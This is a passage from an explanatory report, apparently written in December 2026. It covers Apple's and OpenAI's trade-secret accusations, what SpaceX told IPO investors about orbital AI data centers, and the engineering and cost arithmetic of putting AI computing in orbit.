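Hours before the October 14 hearing, OpenAI told the court that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and later gone back had taken OpenAI's secrets to Apple. OpenAI alleged that the employee had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" to personal accounts, including images of unreleased hardware, engineering data and supplier information, and had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and possibly bring its own claims. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* calls the two companies' allegations nearly identical.

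According to Claims Journal, Apple replied that it has policies against using former employers' secrets and had found nothing to support the accusation. It called the accusation an attempt to distract from the "significant evidence" against OpenAI. The accusation could be true even though its timing looks tactical. If the presentation to executives took place, it would involve Apple's leadership more directly than Apple's own allegations involve Altman. It would not excuse OpenAI, because each company could have taken the other's secrets.

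OpenAI mainly argues that Apple wants to frighten employees out of leaving and has recast "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation". This is a fair response to some of the complaint, since engineers usually have to describe their past work to get a job. But it doesn't explain why Liu downloaded files from Apple's network while he worked for OpenAI.

### The case in December 2026

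Davila's most recent reported order, in late October, required OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). As of early December, there is no sign that he has ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case or that OpenAI has filed claims against Apple. His orders so far have settled what evidence the parties must preserve and share, and none contains a finding that Liu, Tan or OpenAI took a trade secret.

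### How Musk's accusation compares with Apple's

Musk may have taken the verb "steal" from Apple's complaint, in which Apple repeatedly writes that OpenAI "has been stealing" its trade secrets. His other words match the complaint less closely.

Musk accused Altman personally, but Apple did not sue him. Apple names him only in a background paragraph on OpenAI's finances, which describes him as a chief executive under pressure from investors. It doesn't allege that he saw an Apple file, attended any of the interviews or knew what Liu was doing. Apple does claim that misconduct at OpenAI is "exemplified by leadership", which might include Altman, but it describes the theft as extending from the technical staff only as far up as the chief hardware officer.

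The strongest argument for blaming Altman is that he runs the company. OpenAI bought io, put Tan in charge of hardware and, if Apple is right, ignored a warning letter. A chief executive should answer for that, but failing to stop a theft is different from committing one, and Apple doesn't say who at OpenAI read the letter.

The claim that OpenAI took "all" of Apple's technology is plainly wrong. Apple's allegations cover dozens of files, some parts, a metal-finishing process and various facts about suppliers and unreleased products. Its complaint also includes a much longer list of secrets Apple says it owns, from circuit designs to battery systems and the management of its global supply chain, but this is not a list of what OpenAI allegedly took. Apple expects to find misappropriation "many times greater" than its examples, but even that would fall far short of all its technology.

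"Phone technology" is closer to accurate. Liu worked on the iPhone and Tan helped design it, but Apple also mentions the Apple Watch and the MacBook, and it doesn't identify the unreleased products. Logic boards, batteries and metal finishes would be useful in many devices besides phones.

iyO, a startup that makes a computer worn in the ear, has also sued Altman personally, along with OpenAI, io and Ive, over the name "io" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026, opening). In April 2026 the court barred them from using the name for hardware while the case continues, because it found iyO likely to win on its trademark claim. MacTech (2026) reports that in March iyO had added claims of trade secret theft against the existing defendants and Tan. The injunction covers only the name, and the alleged trade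 secrets are iyO's, not Apple's.

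## What SpaceX told investors about data centers in orbit

Altman accused Musk of selling stock-market investors on data centers in space, and of making the data centers sound closer than they are. The first accusation is easier to check than anything in Apple's case, because SpaceX had to describe its plans in writing before it could sell shares. SpaceX did sell investors on the idea, but it also warned them that the idea might fail. It was much vaguer in writing about cost, the most important point, than Musk had been in public.

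### What SpaceX promised in the S-1

SpaceX wrote in its amended S-1, filed on June 1, 2026, that it expected to begin deploying satellites for AI computing "as early as 2028". It called orbital computing a very hard problem that "only we can solve at scale in the near term". Altman's phrase "short-term" is close to SpaceX's wording.

SpaceX's long-term target, which Musk gave in February, is to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year. This would require launching about a million metric tons a year on thousands of flights of Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is still developing. From its founding in 2002 to March 2026, SpaceX launched about 7,400 tons. The company set no date for reaching the target and told investors that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

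The S-1 is also vague about cost. In February, Musk estimated that computing in orbit would be cheaper than on the ground within two to three years, but SpaceX wrote only that orbital data centers could "eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time". When costs fall matters more than whether the first launch comes in 2027 or 2028. SpaceX can launch the satellites even if they are too expensive to compete, but it has a business only if customers would pay more for the same computing on the ground.

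Some of SpaceX's boldest statements were about the present. It wrote that it had "already solved the hardest part" of developing AI satellites, meaning mass production, deployment, network operations and the laser links that connect its Starlink satellites. It also called itself "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale" in a list of milestones that includes the first landing of an orbital rocket booster, though it had not yet flown an AI satellite. These statements could cause SpaceX more legal trouble than the 2028 date because they aren't forecasts, although SpaceX added that "significant work remains".

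SpaceX also told investors that it had found the "largest actionable total addressable market" in history. A total addressable market is everything customers might spend on a kind of product, no matter who sells it. SpaceX estimated its own at $28.5 trillion, a little less than the yearly output of the United States. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of that, but most of the AI figure has little to do with data centers in orbit. SpaceX attributed $22.7 trillion to software and other applications for businesses and only $2.4 trillion to AI infrastructure, the category that includes data centers.

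### What SpaceX warned

Before SpaceX published the S-1, Reuters reviewed a confidential draft in which the company described its plans for orbital computing as "in early stages" and warned that they "may not achieve commercial viability". Gizmodo called the draft "a far cry from the lofty ambitions" in SpaceX's January application to launch up to a million satellites. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted the draft with Musk's January remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI in space was a "no-brainer".

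The warning is weaker evidence against Musk than those articles suggest. In an S-1, companies list almost everything that could go wrong, to protect themselves from lawsuits. SpaceX's lawyers would probably have insisted on such a warning even if every engineer shared Musk's confidence.

The warnings in the June version were still unusually frank. SpaceX wrote that orbital computing and several of its other plans, including a lunar economy and carrying people to Mars, involved "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist". It told buyers that they might not earn a return in the time they expected, "or at all". The first risk in its summary is that a failure or delay in developing Starship would hold up orbital computing and much else. Anyone who read the summary had fair notice that the orbital computing business might never exist.

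SpaceX made a more confident claim in the same offering documents. Telecomlive's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* quotes the company as calling itself "the only company with a commercially viable path" to orbital computing at scale. This doesn't strictly contradict the warning, since a company can have a path to commercial viability and still fail to get there. But an investor who read the claim and skipped the warning would have gotten the wrong impression.

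### The dates Musk and SpaceX gave

Several people gave investors dates. Before the IPO, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, appeared at two investor presentations where executives described a plan to begin with demonstrations, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog. After his July post, Musk repeated the 2027 date on SpaceX's August earnings call, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), and again later that month, according to Ehsan's *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* (2026).

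| Date in 2026 | Speaker and occasion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January | Musk at Davos | AI in space is a "no-brainer", achievable within two to three years |
| Early February | Musk, announcing the merger with xAI | Space will be the cheapest place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years" |
| June 1 | SpaceX in the S-1 | Deployment starts "as early as 2028"; costs fall below those on the ground "eventually" |
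| Before the June 11 pricing | SpaceX executives, to IPO investors | First demonstrations by late 2027 |
| July 11 | Musk on X, to Altman | "We start flying them next year" |
| Early August | Musk on the earnings call | SpaceX plans to launch orbiting AI data centers next year |
| Late August | Musk | Nvidia data centers will be in orbit by 2027 |

Musk's 2027 date and the S-1's 2028 date can both be right, because the first is for a demonstration to test whether the hardware works and the second is for deployment, which means launching many satellites to do paid work. SpaceX built Starlink in the same order, launching two prototypes in February 2018 and the first large batch of satellites in May 2019. If orbital computing took as long, a demonstration in late 2027 would lead to deployment in early 2029. That would still fit "as early as 2028", which gives only the earliest possible date.

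In his July post, though, Musk didn't distinguish between a demonstration and a data center. Someone who knew only the post could reasonably have expected working data centers in 2027. Ehsan argues that the gap between Musk's date and the S-1's matters a lot to shareholders. But executives had described the 2027 plan at the presentations and the press had reported it in June, so the gap matters less than it would if SpaceX had kept the plan from IPO buyers.

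Musk's February forecast about cost is much harder to reconcile with the S-1. The two to three years he gave end in early 2029. If SpaceX starts deployment in January 2028, the earliest date it gave, it will have about 13 months to make computing in orbit cheaper than on the ground, or only a few months if it starts late in 2028. SpaceX didn't repeat Musk's forecast in its S-1 summary, perhaps because its lawyers didn't want the company to be liable for a date that its own schedule made unlikely. Altman could have made a stronger case by quoting the February forecast than by complaining about "short-term" data centers in general.

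### SpaceX's actual business

When it went public, SpaceX earned its profits from satellite internet. The S-1 gives these results for 2025:

| Business | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit | $4.2 billion |
| Space, mainly rocket launches | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss | $3.8 billion |
| AI, including Grok and X | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion loss | $12.7 billion |
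| Whole company | $18.7 billion | $2.6 billion loss | $20.7 billion |

These figures include xAI and X for the whole year, although SpaceX didn't acquire them until February 2026. The AI business lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue and accounted for more than 60 percent of the company's capital spending. None of its revenue came from computing in orbit. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI business lost another $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million.

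In May, a month before SpaceX's IPO, Anthropic agreed to pay the company $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia processors at its ground-based data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI business took in during 2025. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* puts the potential value of SpaceX's computing contracts with Anthropic and Google at more than $70 billion.

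That total assumes that both contracts run to the end. After the first three months, either SpaceX or Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any one time. The contract shows that customers will pay SpaceX for computing, but Anthropic is renting processors in Tennessee and Mississippi, so the contract isn't evidence of what it would pay for processors in orbit. Space Insider nevertheless treats the deals as early evidence of demand for SpaceX's plans.

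### How much of the share price depended on orbit

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, the underwriters could sell up to 83,333,333 more shares, which would bring the total to $86.25 billion. That probably explains the $85.7 billion that Richardson reported in The Nightly. The difference of about $550 million would be consistent with a bank fee of 0.7 percent on the original shares.

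"Public market investors" included many ordinary people. SpaceX reserved up to a tenth of the original shares for individuals in seven European countries and also held public offerings in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany's financial regulator approved the European prospectus as complete, understandable and consistent, but said this was not an endorsement of SpaceX or the shares.

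All the money from the new shares went to SpaceX, not Musk. His own shares are locked up until 2027, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), so he could not have promoted orbital data centers in July and then sold at a higher price. He still had reasons to want a high share price. He owns a large part of the company, and SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software, for $60 billion in shares. Under the terms in the S-1, the number of shares would depend on their average price over the seven trading days before the purchase closed, so the higher the price, the fewer shares SpaceX would have to hand over.

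At the IPO, investors valued SpaceX at about $1.75 trillion, or 94 times its 2025 revenue. They were clearly paying for future growth, which could come from orbital data centers but also from Starlink, cheaper launches, Grok and data centers on the ground.

The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). That is about $60 a share and less than half the IPO valuation. Some buyers had little choice about paying more, because index funds hold whatever shares are in their index. Tech Times reported that funds following MSCI's indexes would have to buy SpaceX within 10 trading days, whatever their managers thought of data centers in orbit.

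A meaningful part of SpaceX's IPO price almost certainly depended on orbital data centers, but nobody can say how much. SpaceX made the idea central to its long-term pitch, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that much of the company's potential growth depended on Starship, with orbital data centers among the businesses it might make possible. But the gap of nearly $1 trillion between Morningstar's figure and the IPO valuation doesn't show how much investors paid for the idea, because someone who thought Morningstar was too cautious about Starlink could have paid $135 without believing in orbital data centers at all.

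Bernstein, an investment research firm, makes the optimistic case, and on December 4 it repeated its target of $268 a share for SpaceX. The News International's *SpaceX shares could nearly double as orbital data center plans gain momentum* (2026) reports that Bernstein's analyst, Douglas Harned, expects about 3,100 Starship missions for AI infrastructure by 2031 and annual revenue of $792 billion, more than 40 times SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

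Bernstein, one of SpaceX's most enthusiastic analysts, doesn't seem to expect the company to reach its target of adding 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit a year by 2031. The current version of Starship can carry 100 tons, so the 3,100 missions in Bernstein's forecast would launch at most 310,000 tons. At 100 kilowatts a ton, that is 31 gigawatts. A later version of Starship that carried twice as much would raise the total to 62 gigawatts.

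### Results and share price since July

SpaceX reported its first results as a public company in early August. Second-quarter revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier to $7.8 billion, but the company lost $541 million and spent $18.4 billion on capital investments. The shares fell by as much as 11 percent, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The revenue Musk predicted is about 32 times the company's annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. He also predicted that Starship could be launching at least once a day "probably a year from now", Fortune reported.

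SpaceX's guidance was mostly about operations on Earth. The company gave no formal forecast for the third quarter or the year, but it repeated its goal of reaching an annualized revenue rate of $100 billion by December. It also aimed to have up to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling for AI by the end of 2027, though about 15 was more realistic, according to S&P Global (2026). At the end of June it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing. If the first demonstrations in orbit don't fly until late 2027, nearly all the new capacity must be on Earth.

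Gerut reports that revenue rose to $14.6 billion in the third quarter and that SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a public company. The AI business, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence", brought in $7.56 billion, more than the connectivity business, which includes Starlink. If Anthropic paid its full monthly fee throughout the quarter, it accounted for about half of the AI revenue. Wheatley (2026) reported in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* that the shares jumped.

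The new revenue helps Musk more than it helps Altman. In June, an investor could reasonably have worried that SpaceX had a money-losing AI business and a distant plan to rescue it with data centers in orbit. By October it had a large and growing AI business in Tennessee and Mississippi, so investors had less need to count on satellites to justify the share price. But SpaceX still spent $19.6 billion on capital investments in the third quarter, more than its revenue, and gave no full-year forecast. Gerut cites figures showing capital spending rising from about $70 billion this year to $197.4 billion in 2028, and debt reaching $350 billion in 2029.

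According to *Rechenzentren im All* (2026), a German report, the Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's million-satellite network, now called Starmind, in November, and SpaceX and Nvidia presented a computer system for it around the start of December. The approval removed one of the risks SpaceX had listed in the S-1, but the commission did not assess whether the satellites would make money. The News International reports, citing Harned, that SpaceX now plans its first launch for late 2027 and full operation in 2028. Full operation can only mean an early group of satellites, since a million would take far longer.

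On December 3 the shares closed at $138.74, about 3 percent above the IPO price, 7.5 percent below the first trade in June and 4.5 percent below the close on the day before Musk and Altman's exchange. If SpaceX's investors have been cheated, the damage hasn't yet appeared in the share price. The largest reported price moves also seem to have had little to do with data centers in orbit, since the shares fell in August after a quarterly loss and rose in October after a quarterly profit.

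### Complaints and lawsuits

Before the IPO, the activist investor SOC Investment Group warned potential buyers that the valuation was inflated and criticized SpaceX's transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering until it had taken steps to protect investors. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reports that she saw "troubling gaps" in the company's books and a "unique and precedent-setting" risk. Both complaints were about the offering as a whole, and SpaceX went ahead with it on schedule.

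As of early December 2026, no shareholder is known to have sued over what Musk or SpaceX said about orbital data centers, and the SEC is not known to have opened an inquiry. This is only weak evidence that the statements were honest. Investors who bought at $135 and still hold their shares have no loss to recover, and SpaceX can't miss its 2027 date until the end of that year. The company's bylaws also require arbitration for some claims. Arbitration is usually private, so a shareholder could already have filed a claim without the public knowing.

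## Whether data centers in orbit can work by the promised dates

Altman's other complaint was that data centers in space won't come soon. They are physically possible, and one startup has already run a language model on a satellite, so whether he is right depends on how much computing has to be in orbit. SpaceX could plausibly fly its first AI satellite in late 2027. Starship, which first reached orbit in September 2026, would have to launch at least 100 times to put a gigawatt of computing in orbit, and thousands of times a year to put a meaningful share of the world's AI computing there.

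### How a satellite would run AI

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Some orbits follow the line between day and night, which keeps a satellite in sunlight 90 to 95 percent of the time. A solar panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy a year as it would at a good site on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI.

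At Davos in January, Musk called solar power in space "10 times cheaper" than on the ground because it needs no batteries, The Next Web reported. But only about half the satellites in SpaceX's plan could do without them. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to objections at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives a sample layout with about 499,000 satellites in near-polar orbits that can stay in sunlight and about as many in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Satellites in the tilted orbits would spend up to about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, where they would need batteries to keep working.

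SpaceX presented its first design, AI1, in the week of its IPO. The satellite would be 20 meters tall with a 70-meter wingspan, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). It would supply 150 kilowatts for computing and cool itself with a liquid radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026). Despite that headline, SpaceX had only presented the design. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a megawatt of computing needs about 5,640 square meters of solar panels, so AI1 would need about 850. The dimensions are believable because a rectangle of 20 by 70 meters has room for those panels and the radiators.

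Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Fans and water carry it away on the ground, but in a vacuum a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Liquid flows past the chips, warms up, and carries the heat to large panels facing empty space. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, each square meter of a panel's surface radiates εσT⁴ watts. T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect radiator. Suppose AI1's panels have an emissivity of 0.9, about what good radiator paint achieves, and a temperature of 300 kelvins, or 27 degrees Celsius:

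1. One face radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or about 413 watts per square meter.
2. Both faces together radiate about 827 watts per square meter of panel.
3. Getting rid of 150,000 watts therefore takes about 180 square meters of panel, roughly 9 meters by 20.

The real radiator would need to be bigger, because this calculation ignores the sunlight and heat from Earth that the panels absorb, and the heat from the satellite's other equipment. Turyshev's base case gives about 375 square meters for the same power. Hotter panels could be smaller. The simple calculation gives 120 square meters at 60 degrees Celsius, but that temperature is near the practical limit, because AI chips automatically slow down at around 84 degrees and the coolant has to stay well below that.

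In Davos, Musk described cooling as a matter of pointing a radiator away from the sun, toward a background only three degrees above absolute zero. This understates the difficulty, because the heat a radiator sheds depends on how large and how warm its panels are, and hardly at all on the cold of space. Still, his idea is more physically plausible than many critics assume. Folding a radiator the size of a tennis court into a rocket is awkward but possible.

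Radiation slowly damages chips and flips bits in their memory. Google exposed one of its own AI chips to a radiation dose of 15 kilorads without a permanent failure. Forethought estimates that this is about 20 times what a shielded chip would absorb in five years at an altitude of 550 kilometers. In the sample layout, SpaceX's satellites fly higher, between 686 and 1,002 kilometers, where the dose is greater. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates a yearly dose of about 1 kilorad at 1,600 kilometers, behind 20 millimeters of water and aluminum. That is about 5 kilorads in five years, so ordinary chips could probably survive if the satellite can carry the shielding. Error-correcting codes repair nearly all flipped bits. The few that remain should do little harm when a model answers questions, but they might spoil a long training run.

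SpaceX plans to move data almost entirely by laser, with radio as a backup. Laser links suit inference (answering users' requests) because each request is small and independent. Training a large model this way is much harder because thousands of processors must constantly exchange results. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers, but training clusters need many times more. Google hopes to reach 1 to 2 terabits per second by flying satellites close together.

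Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit. Meta recorded 419 failures in 54 days while training an AI model on 16,384 processors, and Forethought derives a loss of about 9 percent of processors a year from Meta's data. At that rate, a satellite would lose 38 percent of its computing capacity in five years but still carry the panels and radiators built for all its chips. Operators would launch new satellites to make up the loss. They also could not upgrade a satellite's chips without replacing its panels and radiators, whereas an operator on the ground can put new chips into an old building. The consultancy BCG ranks cooling and maintenance in orbit as the main bottlenecks, ahead of launch.

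### How heavy the satellites would be

SpaceX's target of 100 gigawatts per million metric tons works out to 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At this ratio, AI1 would weigh 1.5 tons, including its solar panels, radiators, computers, lasers and thrusters.

Outside estimates are several times higher. Turyshev estimates 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt for the solar panels, batteries and radiators alone, and 34 to 59 for the whole satellite. Forethought estimates that 145 Starship flights could carry about half a gigawatt, which implies about 43 kilograms per kilowatt if each flight carries 150 tons. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the same amount of power requires four times as many launches as at 10. The table uses 100 tons per flight, the most SpaceX says the current rocket can carry in its reusable form, according to Scientific American (2026).

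| Computing in orbit | AI1 satellites | Flights at 10 kg per kW | Flights at 40 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilowatts | 1 | Part of one | Part of one |
| 1 gigawatt | About 6,700 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 gigawatts | About 67,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 gigawatts | About 667,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The hardware, including the radiators, has to get much lighter. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, Forethought notes, so radiators like them would weigh 77 kilograms per kilowatt, nearly eight times SpaceX's allowance for the entire satellite. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels running warmer could shed about 175 watts per kilogram. Those would still take more than half the allowance, and nobody has flown such panels at close to the necessary size.

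Engineers have proposed lighter designs. The tethered design has a radiator of about 5 kilograms for each 2-kilowatt computer. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar array, so that one panel generates the power, holds the computers and gives off the heat. SpaceX has more experience than anyone else in mass-producing light satellites, so 10 kilograms may be reachable. But that figure describes a future product, and anyone who uses it to estimate 2028 costs is assuming that SpaceX will reach it on the first or second try.

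### What saved electricity would pay for

The main economic argument for orbit is that a satellite's operator doesn't have to buy electricity. Assume that power on the ground costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the satellite lasts five years, about as long as a Starlink satellite. Over those 43,800 hours, each kilowatt of computing saves about $2,630. At SpaceX's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the saving covers launch only if launch costs less than about $263 per kilogram. That limit rises to $350 if ground power costs 8 cents. If power costs 6 cents but the satellites weigh 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit falls to $66.

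Launch costs far more than that today. Forethought puts the present cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, and the public Falcon 9 price that Turyshev uses comes to about $3,400. Starship could change this, depending on how often SpaceX can reuse it. Forethought's estimates assume that each rocket costs $90 million to build:

| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
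|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 tons | About $475 |
| 10 | 1 | 180 tons | About $228 |
| 10 | 10 | 150 tons | About $93 |
| 25 | 25 | 150 tons | About $51 |
| 100 | 100 | 150 tons | About $19 |

These are SpaceX's own costs, and it would charge other customers more. They also assume larger payloads than the current rocket's. With a 100-ton payload, flying each stage ten times would lower the cost only to about $140 per kilogram, which is still below $263. The electricity argument therefore holds once Starship is routinely reusable if the satellites meet SpaceX's weight target, but if they are four times as heavy, each rocket would have to fly dozens of times.

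The sum leaves out many of the costs on both sides. A ground operator also needs cooling equipment, a building, land, staff and often backup power. Cooling takes 7 to 10 percent of the electricity at the most efficient data centers. A satellite operator has to build the solar panels, radiators and lasers, pay for links to the ground, and launch spares.

Data centers in orbit and on the ground both need chips, which cost about $25,600 per kilowatt in Forethought's model, roughly ten times as much as the electricity. If chips in orbit did a tenth less useful work over their lives than the same chips on the ground, the loss would cancel the entire saving on electricity.

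### Two fuller estimates

Forethought's model includes these other costs. It compares several scenarios for a gigawatt of computing over five years, each with the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware. It assumes that ground buildings and power equipment last 20 years and satellites last five.

| Scenario | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
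| Ground, own power with enough batteries to run off the grid | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg and 17 percent lighter hardware | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg and 54 percent lighter hardware | $30.3 billion |

Orbit is therefore 28 percent more expensive than the grid in the cautious case and 7 percent cheaper in the middle one. The middle case requires both lighter hardware and upper stages that each fly about ten times. It also assumes that chips fail no more often in orbit than on the ground and that they are worth nothing after five years. The second assumption slightly favors orbit, because ground operators can keep old chips running for as long as customers want them.

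Turyshev's analysis is more skeptical. By his rule, orbit can compete for ordinary computing only if

Data centers in orbit can match those on the ground on cost only if their cost per kilowatt is no more than that of ground infrastructure. The orbital cost is the sum of the launch and building costs per kilogram, multiplied by the kilograms needed per kilowatt, plus the cost per kilowatt of ground links and operations.

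Turyshev puts ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. For a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, that leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch it, before paying for links or operations. The Falcon 9 launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount. He also requires that the work not involve sending too much data to and from the ground, and that the chips stay busy and last. He thinks orbital computing is credible early on for satellites that process their own data before sending down the results, and for computers that share an existing communications network.

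The comparison with Falcon 9 is harsh, since nobody proposes to launch a million satellites on it. If Starship reached $93 per kilogram, Turyshev's range would leave $157 to $907 per kilogram for building the satellite. Launch would no longer be the main problem, but SpaceX would have to make complicated spacecraft very cheaply. Forethought's middle case has the same difficulty, since it allows $9,400 per kilowatt for the satellite, its launch and its spares, excluding the chips.

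Most other estimates put orbit at a larger cost disadvantage. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit cost about 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. Canales discloses having worked at Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan. Thunder Said Energy, in *Data centers in space*, estimates that orbit costs twice as much and considers debris the biggest risk. Launch prices probably explain much of the disagreement with Forethought, because Forethought's own cautious case, at $250 per kilogram, also clearly favors the ground.

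### The case for going to orbit anyway

Musk's best argument is that a company might pay more for power in orbit if it would have to wait years for power on the ground. By Turyshev's figures, US data centers will need an average of 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts more power each year through 2028. Power projects that opened in 2023 had waited a median of about five years to connect to the grid and start operating. Gas turbine makers have backlogs of several years, and by one count local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US data center projects by mid-2025.

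A company that owns chips but can't plug them in loses about $5,100 per kilowatt for each year of delay, assuming Forethought's chip price and a useful life of five years. That is almost twice what five years of free electricity would save. Satellites avoid local permits, and SpaceX deals mainly with two federal agencies, the FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration. Once the FCC had approved the network, SpaceX could keep adding to it without starting over for each data center.

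SpaceX also controls the only rocket likely to make orbital data centers affordable within a few years. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons and throws away its upper stage, and China's Long March 9 won't fly before 2030. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while rivals pay the price it charges. Forethought suggests SpaceX might reasonably run orbital data centers at a loss at first, to secure the market before anyone else has a comparable rocket. SpaceX has also done things many experts thought impractical, including landing and reusing boosters.

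But companies have found ways to avoid the grid without going to orbit. Musk's xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 122 days and reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas power there. In Forethought's model, a ground site with its own solar and gas power costs slightly less than one on the grid, so avoiding the grid queue need not cost extra while turbines are available. SpaceX is also expanding on the ground first. Permits limit launches too. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. If each carried 100 tons, they could lift 1.45 gigawatts of computing a year at SpaceX's target weight, or about a third of a gigawatt at 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

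### What SpaceX had achieved by December 2026

When Musk told Altman that data centers would start flying in 2027, Starship had never reached orbit. It had flown 11 times by early 2026, and SpaceX had learned to catch the booster with mechanical arms on the launch tower and flown one booster twice. A new version, Starship V3, first flew in May. On July 24, less than two weeks after the posts, it released working Starlink satellites for the first time, on a flight that stayed below orbital speed (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*).

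The autumn flights went much further. Starship reached orbit on September 28 and released satellites there (Wall, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit*, 2026). Its next flight, on November 13, put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit. SpaceX caught the upper stage after 22.5 hours (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026), and CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026) calls this the first recovery of a Starship from orbit. On the same flight, the booster aborted its planned return and exploded in the Gulf (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage After Booster Explodes in Gulf*, 2026).

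The upper-stage catch is the best evidence so far for Musk's schedule, because cheap launch depends on reusing that stage. But SpaceX has yet to fly an upper stage twice, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield Starship's "biggest remaining problem". Starship has launched about once every two months since May. The Falcon 9 booster offers a rough comparison. SpaceX first landed one in December 2015 and flew one for the tenth time in May 2021, more than five years later. If Starship's upper stage took as long, it would reach ten flights in 2032. SpaceX knows far more about reuse now and may be much quicker, though an upper stage returning from orbit travels far faster than a returning booster.

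SpaceX has also made progress with regulators. In its January application, it asked to be excused from the usual deadlines for deploying its satellites, according to an FCC notice (2026). Amazon objected that the plan was speculative and would harm competition. SpaceX answered that the satellites would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up, and that it already operated more than 10,000 satellites with only one inactive in orbit. Most of the more than 1,000 public comments opposed the plan, many because of debris or light pollution.

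The FCC approved the network, Starmind, on November 25. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that SpaceX would "pioneer emergent technology". The satellites will be 70 to 75 meters across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Canales reports that SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033. It must launch all million by 2040, according to *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (Inquisitr, 2026).

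Those deadlines are too loose to be evidence that Musk's dates are realistic. Canales adds that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometers, although nearly all the satellites in SpaceX's layout would fly higher. SpaceX can therefore test satellites in low orbits but needs a further FCC decision before it can fill the network. The license would also cover only 18 months of launches at Musk's target of 100 gigawatts a year, because a million AI1 satellites would provide 150 gigawatts.

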